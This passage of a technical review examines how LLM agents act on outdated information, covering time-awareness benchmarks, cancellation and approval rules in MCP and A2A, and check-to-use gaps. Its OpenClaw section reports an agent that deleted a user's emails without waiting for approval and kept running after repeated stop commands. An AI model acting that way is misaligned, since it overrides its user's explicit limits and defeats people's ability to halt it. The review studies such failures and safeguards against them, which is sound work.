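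The models also called tools more often in longer conversations, even when the elapsed time was about the same. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the models estimate elapsed time from the number of turns. An agent that did this would overestimate the time after exchanging 20 messages in a minute and underestimate it after exchanging two messages a month apart.

When the software calculated the elapsed time and added a note such as "2 minutes passed", most models did no better than with plain timestamps, and the rest gained at most 4%. The Qwen3 models' written reasoning suggests this is because the models rarely took the time into account, as fewer than 4% of the reasoning texts contained a timestamp.

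### What prompting and training changed

A one-sentence reminder to be aware of elapsed time had almost no effect. A longer prompt gave examples, one of which explained that a soil sensor reading of "Wet" needs checking again after four days but not after five minutes. The longer prompt helped the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini substantially, but helped most of the others little or not at all.

Training worked much better. Cheng and colleagues used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one in each pair more likely. They required a wider margin between the two responses when the human judges had agreed more strongly. All five models improved greatly after one pass through the training data.

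The researchers trained the models on 50 scenarios and tested them on the other 26, so the models could not have just memorized which topics need a new call. But the same procedure generated both sets, using the same kinds of follow-up question, and none of the trained models had more than 8 billion parameters. The result shows that small models can learn this judgment from examples. It does not show whether they would apply it in the middle of a long job with dozens of tools.

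### Reading the clock and ignoring it

An agent can also check the date and then ignore it. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who books a medical check-up for May 6. The assistant saves notes about fasting and documents. On June 5 the user returns and asks how to plan the evening. The notes are unchanged, but the appointment has passed, and no record shows whether the user went.

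Su and colleagues gave five models a clock tool and a series of such conversations. The four models with visible reasoning checked the clock 93.5% of the time when the question had no date. The researchers then examined 346 answers from these four models in which the agent had the current date and the appointment was over. In 342 of them, the reasoning included a statement that the date had passed, but 116 of those 342 answers still treated the appointment as upcoming.

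Almost all of these contradictions came from two models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash produced them in 67% of its answers and Qwen3.5 in 60%, while the newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash produced none in its 84 answers. Current models can therefore avoid the error, but the comparison does not show which change between the two DeepSeek versions removed it.

Adding the current date to the question reduced the number of answers that treated the appointment as upcoming from 71 to 28 in 118 matched pairs. Stating outright that the appointment date had passed reduced it from 73 to 0 in 123 pairs. This seems to conflict with TicToc, where stating the elapsed time barely helped. The difference is probably that an agent told "2 minutes passed" still has to judge whether the information is good, which it doesn't have to do when told "the date has passed."

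That sentence solved only part of the problem. In 54% of the answers that followed it, the agent used wording associated with a completed event, which might suggest that the user had attended. Some of this wording was hedged, but the record showed only that the date had passed.

### Elapsed time as a separate input

*ChronoState* (Siavoshian, Ramadan et al., 2026) tests giving a model the elapsed time through a separate channel instead of in the text. In a typical item, the prompt says that a saved result is valid for ten minutes, and the software supplies the time since the agent saved it. The agent should reuse the result after five minutes and refresh it after 30. Some items combine several limits. For example, if the agent has also used up its request quota, which resets after an hour, it should wait at the 30-minute mark.

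The software turns the number of seconds into 31 values: sines and cosines at 15 time scales, plus a logarithm. Small trained components convert these into a multiplier γ and an offset β, which adjust the model's internal activations h at each layer:

h′ = h + α(γh + β)

The weight α starts at zero, so the model initially behaves like the original. Training adjusts only α and the other added parts, which make up 0.3% of all parameters. The base model was the small Qwen2.5-3B, which chose among four actions each time.

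| How the model received the elapsed time | Correct actions |
|---|---|
| Not at all, without training | 37.3% |
| In the prompt, without training | 37.4% |
| Through the separate channel, with training | 93.1% |
| In the prompt, with training | 98.9% |

As in TicToc, writing the time into the prompt did not help an untrained small model, and training made a large difference. The model was less accurate with the separate channel than with timestamps it had been trained to use. Siavoshian and colleagues value the channel for control, because text from a user or a web page cannot alter it. But the channel depends on a correct clock. When the researchers swapped in the elapsed time from another item, accuracy fell to 33.2%, and the model mostly chose the action that suited the wrong time.

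The trained model also generalized poorly to a new type of item. Its training included quotas only in combination with other limits, and it answered 50.7% of items about quotas alone correctly.

Siavoshian and colleagues recommend ordinary code for the simplest of these decisions. A program that compares 30 minutes with a ten-minute limit is always right if someone has set the limit correctly.

### Information that an event overturns

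A time limit suits information that expires with age, such as a saved price or a login session. Other information, such as a home address, has no natural expiry. An address may be correct for ten years and wrong the day after a move, so an agent can infer little from its age about whether it is still correct. The agent has to learn of the move and work out what else the move changes.

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, tested this with 400 scenarios. Each places two statements far apart in a conversation history of up to 150,000 tokens. The later statement makes the earlier one untrue without mentioning it. In one example, a user says that they cycle to work every day, and months later asks how to recover from a broken leg. The researchers then ask three questions:

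- Does the user still commute by bicycle?
- Since the user rides every day, can you write a maintenance plan for the bicycle?
- Can you suggest a commuting plan for this week?

Only the opening question points to the problem. The maintenance request is worded as if the old fact were still true, and the commuting request requires the agent to remember the injury without a reminder.

Some scenarios change a fact directly, as when a user who lived in Seattle sets up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. Others, like the one with the broken leg, change one fact in a way that affects another. The table shows the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best existing model tested, and for CUPMEM, a memory system that Chao and colleagues built.

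| Type of question | Gemini, same fact | Gemini, related fact | CUPMEM, same fact | CUPMEM, related fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the old fact still holds | 92% | 69% | 91% | 89% |
| Assumes the old fact | 30% | 14% | 78% | 75% |
| Needs the new fact without mentioning it | 71% | 55% | 32% | 43% |

Gemini averaged 55.2%, followed by Qwen3.5-27B at 31.3%. GPT-5.4 averaged 15.7%. Gemini usually identified an outdated fact when asked about it directly, but it usually complied with requests that assumed the fact was still true. This matters in a pipeline because one agent's request often contains assumptions that the next agent has no particular reason to question.

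CUPMEM averaged 68.0% using GPT-4o-mini, which scored 8.7% by itself. Whenever a new statement arrives, CUPMEM searches for older memories that it could affect, including ones on related subjects, and keeps, replaces or retires each one. If an old fact no longer holds but its replacement is unclear, CUPMEM marks the current value as unknown. The agent later answers only from memories that passed this review. CUPMEM was still much worse than Gemini at applying a new fact that the question did not mention.

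Some scenarios require a less certain inference than the one about the broken leg. In one, the agent is supposed to infer that a user no longer lives in Portland because they found a scorpion in their boot during a spell of dry heat. But the user might just be traveling, and it would be sensible for an agent to ask before changing the address. Failing a scenario like this is weaker evidence of a bad memory than recommending a bicycle to someone with a broken leg.

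Agents have trouble even when the user states the change. Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, gave agents tasks such as paying a refund whose agreed amount had changed in a later conversation. One type of memory searched past conversations and returned the old and new amounts together without showing which was newer. Agents running on GPT-4.1 mini completed 35% to 70% of these tasks with this memory, depending on the subject area, and 75% to 100% with a memory that overwrote the old value.

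The search found the latest value in 55 of the cases, but the agent acted on it in only 30. Finding the latest value is therefore not enough if an outdated one remains next to it.

### When the clock runs while the agent thinks

In most tests of agents, nothing changes until the agent acts. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) simulates a smartphone whose clock keeps running while the model generates text, so emails arrive, friends reply, and deadlines pass in the meantime. The software shows the agent new notifications only between its steps, much like the mailboxes described at the start.

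One of the time-limited tasks asks the agent to message each colleague the user is meeting that day and find out who should order the cab. If nobody answers within three minutes, the agent has to order the cab itself. A program then checks every action that changed something, including whether it happened within the allowed time.

| Model | Multi-step tasks without a time limit | Time-limited tasks |
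|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 31.9% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 52.7% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 69.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2% | 7.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.9% | 8.1% |

More reasoning made GPT-5 better at ordinary tasks and worse at those with a time limit. To measure how much response time affected scores, Froger and colleagues reran the time-limited tasks without counting the time the models spent generating text. The score for GPT-5 with high reasoning rose from 0.0% to 34.4%, and the score for Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 8.1% to 26.7%.

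GPT-5 still failed about two-thirds of the tasks with its thinking time removed, so a faster model alone would not solve them. Some of these failures came from the test setup, which allowed one tool call at a time although some tasks needed several actions within a narrow window. Froger and colleagues suggest that agents reason briefly by default and save long reasoning for steps that need it.

These are 2025 models, and newer ones do better on at least one similar test. In *Words to World* (2026), agents control a simulated home that keeps changing while they observe and reason. Claude Code running on Opus 5 met every timing requirement in 10 of 15 tasks, and OpenAI's Codex did so in 8, with either Astra or Sol. These agents still missed at least one timing requirement in a third or more of the tasks. There are only 15 tasks and they differ from Gaia2's, so the scores cannot be used to measure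 how much the models have improved.

### When a result reaches the next agent without its date

Most of these experiments involved a single agent that could, in principle, see when it had obtained its information. In a pipeline, the receiving agent may see only when the last message was sent. Suppose agent A reads a stock level at 9:00, agent B includes it in a summary at 9:38, and agent C acts on the summary at 9:40. The message is then two minutes old, but the stock level is 40 minutes old. If the stock changes every 20 minutes on average, as in the earlier example, the chance that the value is out of date is 86%. An estimate based on the age of the message would be 10%.

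Even an agent that tracked time perfectly would make this mistake, because it isn't told when the original reading was taken. The training that worked in TicToc therefore helps a pipeline only if the result includes that time.

*Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) follows a tool result through one agent system. The software converts the result to text, trims it to fit a size limit, drops older turns from the conversation, and passes on only what a worker includes in its report. Any of these steps can remove the date attached to a number while keeping the number.

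*Facts Without Rules* (2026) found much the same problem with privacy labels. Agents passed on a fact but dropped the label restricting who could see it, and the next agent disclosed the fact because it had never received the restriction. The paper recommends putting such labels in separate, typed fields so that they don't depend on how an agent words its summary. The same remedy should work for the time of a reading, which a summary can also easily leave out.

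*Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) checks at each stage whether an agent has kept a claim's source, evidence, support status and record of earlier handoffs. It does not separately check the date of the original observation, which would be a useful addition. If each agent kept the date 95% of the time, the date would survive four handoffs only about 81% of the time.

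Keeping the date does not guarantee that the next agent will use it. In *TRAP* (2026), a security study, an agent received an old tool result from another task. When the result did not include its age, the agent wrongly acted on it in all ten trials. When labels clearly marked it as very old, the agent still acted on it in six. With so few trials, chance could explain the difference, but the six failures fit Su and colleagues' finding that agents can have the date and disregard it.

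In a March 2026 statement about outages in its online store, Amazon said that an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon did not say whether the wiki page had a date or whether the tool gave that date to the engineer.

Accounts differ on how much the advice contributed to the outage. Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI" and blamed systems that let one team's mistake spread too far. Fortune (2026) cites a Financial Times report that an internal document prepared for a meeting originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but that this reference was removed before the meeting. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code.

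The single-agent scores cannot be converted into failure rates for pipelines, because a pipeline can do better or worse than its individual agents. Ordinary code between agents can record the time of each reading and reject any that is past its age limit, and a later agent can read the source again. However, each agent also adds its own delay and may present an old result as a new conclusion.

Preserving the date of a piece of information helps only if the information expires with age. If the user moves house at 9:10, an address read at 9:00 is wrong at 9:11, although it is only 11 minutes old. *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (2026) proposes recording what each decision depends on, so that software can send later updates to the decisions they affect. In a pipeline, that record would have to include decisions by agents that never read the address and received only a delivery plan that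 another agent had based on it.

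## Late cancellations and outdated approvals in agent protocols

A correction that reaches an agent too late to change its decision may still stop the action if the action can be cancelled. The two main open standards for agents each define a way to cancel. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, connects agents to tools. The agent's software, called the client, sends requests to a server that runs the tools. Agent2Agent (A2A) lets one agent give another a whole task, even if different companies built the two agents.

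MCP's current version came out on July 28, 2026. Developers download its main software kits nearly half a billion times a month, according to the announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A2A is at version 1.0, which the Linux Foundation describes as its first stable specification. MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* list that version for a connector released in November 2026.

Both specifications use MUST for what a program is required to do, SHOULD for what it may skip only with good reason, and MAY for what is optional.

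### What the two protocols require

| Subject | MCP, July 2026 | A2A 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledging a message | Required when a client cancels or updates a long-running task; an ordinary cancellation gets no reply | Required: the agent returns a task or a direct answer |
| Reporting progress | Optional | Required if the client asked for a live stream; otherwise the client can ask for the status |
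| Timeouts | Recommended for every request | No time limit on a call that waits for the result |
| Recognizing a repeated request | Not enforced | Optional, using the message's ID |
| Stopping canceled work | Recommended for ordinary requests, optional for long-running tasks | The agent attempts it, with no guarantee of success |

A client using the Model Context Protocol (MCP) can ask for progress reports, but the server may send none, so a lack of reports does not indicate a problem. The client may restart its timeout each time a report arrives. With a 30-second timeout and a report every 20 seconds, it could wait forever, so MCP also recommends a maximum wait that progress reports cannot extend.

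Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* describes an extension for longer jobs in which the server replies with a task ID and the client checks back for the result. The server must not send the ID until a query for that task would succeed. A task's status can be working, waiting for input, completed, failed or canceled. "Failed" covers only errors at the protocol level. A task is marked "completed" even if its tool ran to the end and returned an error, so an agent that takes "completed" to mean success can miss a failure.

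A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* has similar states and adds "rejected", for work an agent declines, and a state for tasks waiting for authorization. A client that checks a task's status and then subscribes to updates could miss a change between the two steps, so A2A requires the first message of every subscription to contain the task's current state.

The A2A specification is inconsistent about when an agent must reply to a message. Its description of sending a message requires an immediate reply, but its description of the settings makes the call wait by default until the task ends or needs input. A client built for immediate replies might time out after 30 seconds and treat a working agent as failed.

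### When a broken connection counts as a cancellation

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) recently reversed its rule on lost connections. Under *Transports* (Model Context Protocol, 2025), a server was not supposed to treat a disconnection as a cancellation, and it could let the client reconnect and collect missed messages. Under *Streamable HTTP* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the server must treat a closed connection as a cancellation. MCP also removed redelivery, according to its list of changes (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so a client that loses its connection must resend the request with a new ID.

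Under the new specification, each request has its own connection, so a disconnection identifies the request it affects. The specification therefore describes a disconnection as unambiguous, but the server still can't determine whether the client cancelled the request or its network failed.

Suppose an agent asks a tool to order 30 units of stock. The tool places the order, and the connection breaks before the reply gets through. The server treats the break as a cancellation, but it is too late to stop the order. The client sends the request again under a new ID, and the supplier ships 60 units.

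*Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a guide from the US National Security Agency, warned in May that MCP does not itself make requests safe to repeat and that developers may overlook this. The problem is more pressing in the July version of MCP, because the second request has a new ID, which hides that it is a repeat. The tool therefore needs an order number among its inputs that stays the same on every attempt.

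With the change, servers no longer have to keep information about a client between requests, so any of a company's servers can handle any request. The Tasks extension also lets a client that has saved a long job's task ID check on the job after a crash. But if the connection breaks before the ID arrives, the client can't look the task up, because the extension has no way to list tasks. A2A has a list operation, so a client can search for a task whose ID it never received.

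### A cancellation sent while the task is finishing

Suppose the client asks for the 30 units and then learns that a delivery has already arrived, so it cancels the request. The table shows the possible sequences of events for an ordinary MCP request.

| Order of events | Units ordered | What the server has on record | What the client has on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cancellation arrives and the server stops before ordering | 0 | No order placed | Cancellation sent |
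| The cancellation arrives while the server is waiting for the supplier's answer | 0 or 30 | An order with an unknown outcome | Cancellation sent |
| The server places the order, then the cancellation arrives before the reply goes out | 30 | An order placed | Cancellation sent |
| The server places the order and replies, and the reply crosses with the cancellation | 30 | An order placed | Cancellation sent, and a late reply that it should ignore |
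| The cancellation never arrives, and the server orders and replies | 30 | An order placed, no cancellation | Cancellation sent, and a late reply that it should ignore |

The client has exactly the same information in the first three cases, although the number of units differs. It therefore cannot determine from "Cancellation sent" whether the work stopped.

Under Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026), a server that receives a cancellation should stop the work and send no response. It may ignore the cancellation if it does not recognize the request, has already finished, or cannot stop. Both sides must "gracefully" handle cancellations that arrive after the work has finished, but the specification does not define what that involves.

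The advice to ignore late replies makes sense for a search whose results nobody needs any more. If the request was to place an order, ignoring the reply discards the only evidence that the order went through. The protocol only recommends ignoring late replies, so a client can keep those for requests that change something and still comply. Over HTTP, though, the client cancels by closing the connection that would have carried the reply, so it has to find out some other way whether the request took effect.

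The Tasks extension gives the client a better chance of learning whether a cancellation worked. The server must acknowledge receiving the cancellation, but it does not have to stop, and the task may still end as "completed". A client that keeps checking the task's status will see this. But the extension also allows a client to delete its records of the task as soon as it sends the cancellation, and a client that does so may never learn that the task was completed.

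An A2A agent answers a cancellation with the task's updated state, but the meaning of that state can vary between products. According to Redpanda's *rpk ai agent a2a task cancel*, an agent that has already finished returns its final state unchanged, so "completed" means the cancellation came too late. In Agno's *Cancel Agent Task*, "canceled" confirms only that the software has recorded the request, and the worker may still be running. Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1* says clients should expect no more updates after a cancellation if the agent supports cancelling. A client would then be unable to tell from the lack of updates whether the worker had stopped or was still finishing.

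Even an accurate "canceled" status doesn't show what the task did before it stopped. If an agent stops after sending 200 of 500 emails, the task is canceled, but 200 emails have already gone out. Reversing such effects takes separate undo actions, where those exist.

Cancellations are more likely to take effect too late with LLM agents, which may read them only between steps. If each step takes two minutes, a cancellation that arrives at a random moment waits one minute on average, and the agent may take another action before reading it. In a pipeline, the cancellation may also have to pass from a planning agent to a working agent and then to the server running a tool. If each of the three has an independent 90% chance of stopping in time, the chance that all three do is about 73%.

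A server can settle the race with a conditional write to its own records. Just before ordering, it changes the job's status to "ordering", but only if the status is still "working". A cancellation changes the status to "canceled" under the same condition. Only the first of these writes can succeed, so the server can reliably tell the client either that no order will go out or that the cancellation came too late. If the server crashes just after changing the status to "ordering", it has to check with the supplier whether the order arrived.

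The server's answer can still get lost, but the client can keep asking until one gets through. The two generals problem doesn't prevent this, because the client only needs to learn the outcome eventually.

### Approvals based on an earlier state

A person's approval can be overtaken in the same way. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) describes how a tool asks for confirmation:

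1. The client asks the server to run a tool.
2. The server replies with a question for the user, and can attach a block of data that only the server can interpret.
3. The client shows the user the question.
4. The client sends the original request again with the user's answer and the attached data.
5. The server carries out the action or asks another question.

In the announcement of the new version, the database company Supabase gives two uses: confirming the price of a new project and confirming a query that would delete data.

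Suppose an agent asks to delete all accounts that nobody has used for a year. At 10:00 the query matches 12 accounts, and the server asks the user to approve. At 10:02 another agent imports old records and accidentally blanks the last-login dates of 3,000 active accounts. The query counts accounts with a blank date as unused, so when the user approves at 10:04, the server deletes 3,012 accounts.

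MCP recommends that the attached data include the user's identity, a short expiry time, and a fingerprint of the request, so that the server can reject an answer that does not match. All three checks would pass here, because the same user answered within four minutes and the request was identical. Only the accounts that the request matched had changed, and none of the checks covers those.

A short expiry time reduces the risk. If the relevant data changes every 20 minutes on average, as in the earlier example, an approval given after four minutes has an 18% chance of being out of date. After an hour, the chance is 95%. A five-minute limit keeps the chance to 22% or less, but users will find that some of their approvals have expired.

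The server would be safer if it stored the 12 account numbers with the question. When the approval arrived, it would rerun the query and delete the accounts only if the list was the same, doing both in one database transaction so that nothing could change in between. If the list had grown, it would ask again, which the protocol allows. In a busy database, the server should ask again only about changes that matter to the user, such as an added account, or the questions might never end. Choosing between asking about every change and asking only about those that matter is the same as choosing between the version check and the condition check that Zheng and colleagues compared.

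In the Tasks extension, every question within a task has its own label, which the server can't reuse. If the server detects that the data has changed while the user is deciding, it can replace the question with a new one, and it should then ignore a late answer to the old question.

Servers also need to guard against accepting the same approval twice. A client that loses its connection after sending an approved request may send the same approval again, and all three recommended checks will still pass until the approval expires. The specification warns about this and requires a server to keep its own record of used approvals when an approval must count only once.

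An approval can also become outdated when the approved tool changes. According to the NSA's guide, after a user approves an MCP server, the server's capabilities or access to data can often change without a new approval, and the user may never find out.

### How often agents leave a gap between checking and acting

Security researchers use the term "time-of-check to time-of-use" (TOCTOU) for faults that arise between a check and the action that relies on it. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) tested LLM agents for these faults with TOCTOU-Bench, a set of 66 realistic user tasks. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, calls *Mind the Gap* the first study devoted to the problem in LLM agents.

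Lilienthal and Hong adapted three remedies from computer security. Prompt rewriting rewords the user's request before the agent starts. State integrity monitoring watches for changes to information the agent has checked. Tool-fusing combines the check and the action in a single tool, so the agent has no time to reason between them.

With all three remedies, the rate of these faults in the agents' runs fell from 12% to 8%, which left two-thirds of the faults in place. If each task ran once, that would be a drop from about eight tasks to about five, which could easily be chance. Tool-fusing can't help when the agent has to reason about what it found or a person has to approve the action, because the check and the action then can't be one step.

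A gap causes harm only if something changes during it, so the 12% is not a rate of harm. At the earlier example's rates, with two minutes of thinking and a change every 20 minutes, roughly 1% of runs would involve outdated information. That estimate assumes the changes are accidental, but Lilienthal and Hong were also concerned with deliberate ones.

The review also covers a later study of ten open-source browser agents. The same race was common among them, because a page can change between the agent's plan and its click. Few websites offer anything like a conditional write, so the agent can usually only recheck the page just before it clicks.

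### The OpenClaw agent that did not stop

In February 2026, an AI agent deleted emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, a researcher who works on safety and alignment at Meta, and continued after she told it to stop. The agent, OpenClaw, ran on a Mac mini in her home. Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune that Yue had tried the same procedure on a test inbox for weeks without trouble.

Yue had told the agent to suggest emails to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to." According to Yue's account, quoted in Willison (2026), the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software shortens the agent's context to make room, and the agent lost the instruction.

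Willison also describes Yue's screenshots of the conversation, in which she asked the agent at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing. She told it "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but it kept running commands. Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that she shut down all the processes there. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails, while Goldman describes it as the entire inbox.

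In the first of two failures, the request to wait for approval arrived in time and was never out of date, but it disappeared from the agent's context. Neither faster delivery nor a freshness check on the emails would have helped. Tom's Hardware notes that OpenClaw has a memory file that survives compaction, so an instruction saved there would probably have remained available.

The second failure was that the stop messages had no effect, and the published accounts do not establish why. The messages may have waited in a queue while the agent finished a step. One of its commands had a comment about looping until everything old was gone, and if the loop ran as a single command, the agent could not have read anything new until it ended. Alternatively, the agent may have read the messages and carried on. According to Tom's Hardware, readers told Yue that OpenClaw has a built-in command, the single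 word "stop". None of the three messages in the screenshots was just that word.

The agent later apologized and admitted breaking the rule, but this doesn't show that it had read the stop messages at the time, because a model can write a plausible apology either way. To tell whether the agent ignored the messages or received them too late, investigators would need a log of when each message entered its context and when each deletion began.

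Shutting down the processes worked because it did not depend on the model reading anything. Software outside the model could also have enforced the rule about waiting for approval. If the email tool had required confirmation from Yue, rather than from the model, before each batch of deletions, compaction could not have removed the rule.

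## Which freshness checks, acknowledgements and escalation rules to train and test

Agents and the software around them need rules for when to check, what to confirm and when to ask for help. Software can easily enforce a rule that every deletion needs approval, but most actions in a pipeline are less clear-cut. Rereading every source before every step would waste time and tokens, while agents that never reread end up acting on stale information.

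### When a recheck is worth its cost

An agent should reread a source when the expected loss from skipping the check is greater than the cost of making it. Let L be the loss from acting on stale information and C the cost of a check, including the delay, in the same units. If r is the rate of change and t is the age of the agent's copy, the agent should recheck when

L × (1 − exp(−rt)) > C

Solving for t gives the age at which a check becomes worthwhile:

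t = −(1/r) × ln(1 − C/L)

For the record that changes every 20 minutes on average, if the loss from acting on a stale value is 50 times the loss from making a check, the threshold is 1,200 seconds × 0.0202, or about 24 seconds. It is about four and a half minutes if the ratio is five, and 1.2 seconds if the ratio is 1,000.

The rate r should count only changes that would alter the decision. If one change in five would do so, the 24-second threshold becomes two minutes. Cheng and colleagues asked their human judges to weigh elapsed time and speed of change, and the formula also takes the stakes into account.

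A freshness check can't detect changes made after it. Suppose the agent rereads the record and then thinks for 60 seconds before writing. The chance of a change in that minute is 1 − exp(−60/1,200), or 4.9%. If writing from a stale record loses the equivalent of 50 checks, the expected loss is 2.4 checks, so the agent should check again. If it then thinks for another minute before writing, it faces the same 4.9% risk.

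High-stakes writes therefore need a check at the moment of writing, with no reasoning between the check and the write. Zheng and colleagues tested this by forcing a change between a program's check and its separate write. The program made unsafe writes in 45.5% of cases, the same rate as a program that did not check at all. Conditional writes made none under the conditions they covered, and typically took 0.1 to 0.2 milliseconds.

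An earlier check can still save work. If the agent's copy is 20 minutes old, it has a 63% chance of being stale, so rereading it before two minutes of reasoning may keep the agent from wasting that time.

An agent that watches a record all day needs a refresh schedule instead of a rule for one decision. Ferguson and Kleinrock (2023), in *Optimal Update Times for Stale Information Metrics Including the Age of Information*, proved when to refresh a copy that loses value as it ages. The agent should refresh when the copy's current value per minute falls to its average since the last refresh, after subtracting the value given up to refresh. In one of their examples, a copy's value per minute equals the probability that it is still correct. For the 20-minute record, if each refresh gives up as much value as four minutes of correct information provides, the agent should refresh every 16.5 minutes.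 If each refresh gives up more than 20 minutes' worth, the agent should never refresh.

The source can also notify agents when something changes, so they don't have to keep asking. *Token Coherence* (Parakhin, 2026) adapts a method that computer processors use to keep their local copies of memory consistent. When one agent changes a document, the other agents' copies become invalid, and each agent fetches the new version only when it needs it. A cap limits how many steps an agent may work from an old copy in case a notice is lost. In simulations, this used 84% to 95% fewer tokens than resending every document to every agent at every step. Parakhin has not tested it with real agents. Because the cap counts steps rather than time, three steps of two minutes each would allow a copy to become six minutes old, by which time the example record has a 26% chance of being stale.

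Few existing systems seem to make such checks. *Always-On Agents*, a 2026 survey of agents with long-lasting memory, found that 87 of the works it covers touch on validating stored records, but that most do so only by filtering search results.

### Why sending more updates can make them older

If stale information is the problem, sending updates as fast as possible looks like the obvious remedy. Kaul, Yates and Gruteser showed in 2012 that it can make things worse. They studied the age of information, which is the time since the source produced the newest update that the receiver has processed. When updates come at random times and wait in line, and processing times also vary at random, the average age is

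age = (1/μ) × (1 + 1/ρ + ρ²/(1 − ρ))

where μ is the number of updates the receiver can process per minute and ρ is the share of the time it is busy. The term 1/ρ reflects the wait for the next update, which shrinks as the sender speeds up. The last term reflects the queue, which grows without limit as ρ approaches 1. For a receiver that needs one minute per update on average, the formula gives:

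| Average time between updates | Share of time the receiver is busy | Average age of its information |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 10% | 11.0 minutes |
| 2 minutes | 50% | 3.5 minutes |
| 67 seconds | 90% | 10.2 minutes |
| 63 seconds | 95% | 20.1 minutes |

The best update rate keeps the receiver busy about 53% of the time. Sending an update every 67 seconds is almost as bad as sending one every ten minutes.

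According to *Update or Wait* (Sun, Uysal-Biyikoglu and colleagues, 2016), sending each update as soon as the last one arrives avoids a queue but does not always give the freshest information either. An update sent right after an instant delivery contains almost nothing new, yet it may occupy a slow channel for minutes. Suppose delivery times repeat in the pattern 0, 0, 2 and 2 minutes. If each update is sent immediately, the receiver's information is 2 minutes old on average. Waiting half a minute after each instant delivery reduces that to 1.85 minutes.

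An LLM agent that reads its whole mailbox at each step avoids the queue, but it ends up with both old and new values in its context. The mailbox can replace an unread status report with a newer one. It must not do this with instructions such as "add 20", because the agent has to carry out every one.

The reply to an update request also ages on its way back. In *Utilizing the Perceived Age to Maximize Freshness in Query-Based Update Systems*, Liyanaarachchi, Ulukus and Akar (2026) work out when to query a changing source if replies take time. The recheck rule also measures age from the original reading.

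### Received, understood and done

A fresh message helps only if the recipient takes it in and acts on it. An acknowledgement can confirm any of three things, and each kind of confirmation exposes different errors.

| What the reply confirms | Who should produce it | Errors it exposes | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received | The message software, when the text enters the agent's context | Lost messages and messages still in the mailbox | Misread or ignored messages |
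| Understood | The receiving agent, by restating the content and its next action | Missing content, misreadings, requirements mistaken for suggestions | Promises the agent later breaks |
| Done | The tool or store, by returning the resulting state | Work that never happened or went wrong | Changes made after the reply |

Aviation has long used acknowledgements that confirm understanding. In a readback, a pilot repeats the content of an instruction so that the air traffic controller can correct any mistake. *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues, 2017) examined ten hours of radio traffic from the Kansas City control center. It found nine incorrect readbacks among 1,169 clearances and instructions (0.77%), eight involving a radio frequency and one an altitude. Controllers corrected seven of the nine.

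Nine errors are too few to measure the controllers' correction rate precisely, so the true figure could be from about 40% to 97%. An earlier study of similar traffic, which Lennertz and colleagues cite, found an almost identical error rate of 0.76%, and 11% of those errors went uncorrected.

Missing replies were more common than wrong ones. Controllers repeated 5.5% of their transmissions containing instructions because the pilot did not respond promptly. Pilots took 8 seconds on average to answer a frequency change, but one took 8 minutes and 20 seconds. A readback procedure therefore also needs a timeout.

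People often don't repeat a message back unless procedure requires it. *The use of specific coordination behaviours to manage information processing*, a study of hospital trauma teams, found that most confirmations were just "yes" or "OK". These replies acknowledge a message without showing whether the listener heard it correctly.

For agents, repeating the words may not be enough, because a language model can easily copy a sentence and then not follow it. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, found a related problem in handovers. They confirmed that one agent had correctly identified a condition that had to be met before work could continue and then varied how the next agent learned of it. The condition always remained binding when the next agent received it directly, but summaries and plans repeatedly turned it into a caveat that the agent could mention and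 set aside.

A useful readback between agents would therefore state what the agent will do next and what it may not do yet. "I will not deploy until the security test passes" can expose a misunderstanding that "Noted, the security test is pending" would hide. The readback should also include the instruction's version number. Yang and colleagues describe a case where agent A sends out a plan, agent B sends a correction, and agent C starts on the original before the correction arrives. If C replied "starting on plan version 1", software could compare that number with the current version and stop C before it did any harm.

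The evidence for readback comes from people, and its benefit between LLM agents has been proposed but not shown. Each readback also adds a message, so it makes most sense for handovers where a misunderstanding would cause serious problems. Receipts need less computation because ordinary software can produce them without calling a model. During long periods without messages, a heartbeat is a better signal than a missing receipt.

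### When to proceed, recheck, wait or escalate

When an agent's information is in doubt, the right response depends on whether the agent can undo the action, how much harm a delay would cause, and whether its sources conflict.

| State of the information | The action is cheap to undo | The action cannot be undone |
|---|---|---|
| Younger than the recheck threshold | Proceed | Proceed, but with a shorter threshold because the loss is larger |
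| Older than the threshold | Recheck, then proceed | Recheck at the moment of acting |
| An update is on its way | Proceed if waiting would cost more than undoing | Wait until a deadline, then escalate |
| The source is unreachable | Proceed and report the doubt | Escalate |
| Sources disagree after a fresh reading | Follow the source that holds the original record, and report the conflict | Escalate |

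These rules follow from the costs involved, but no experiment has tested them as a set.

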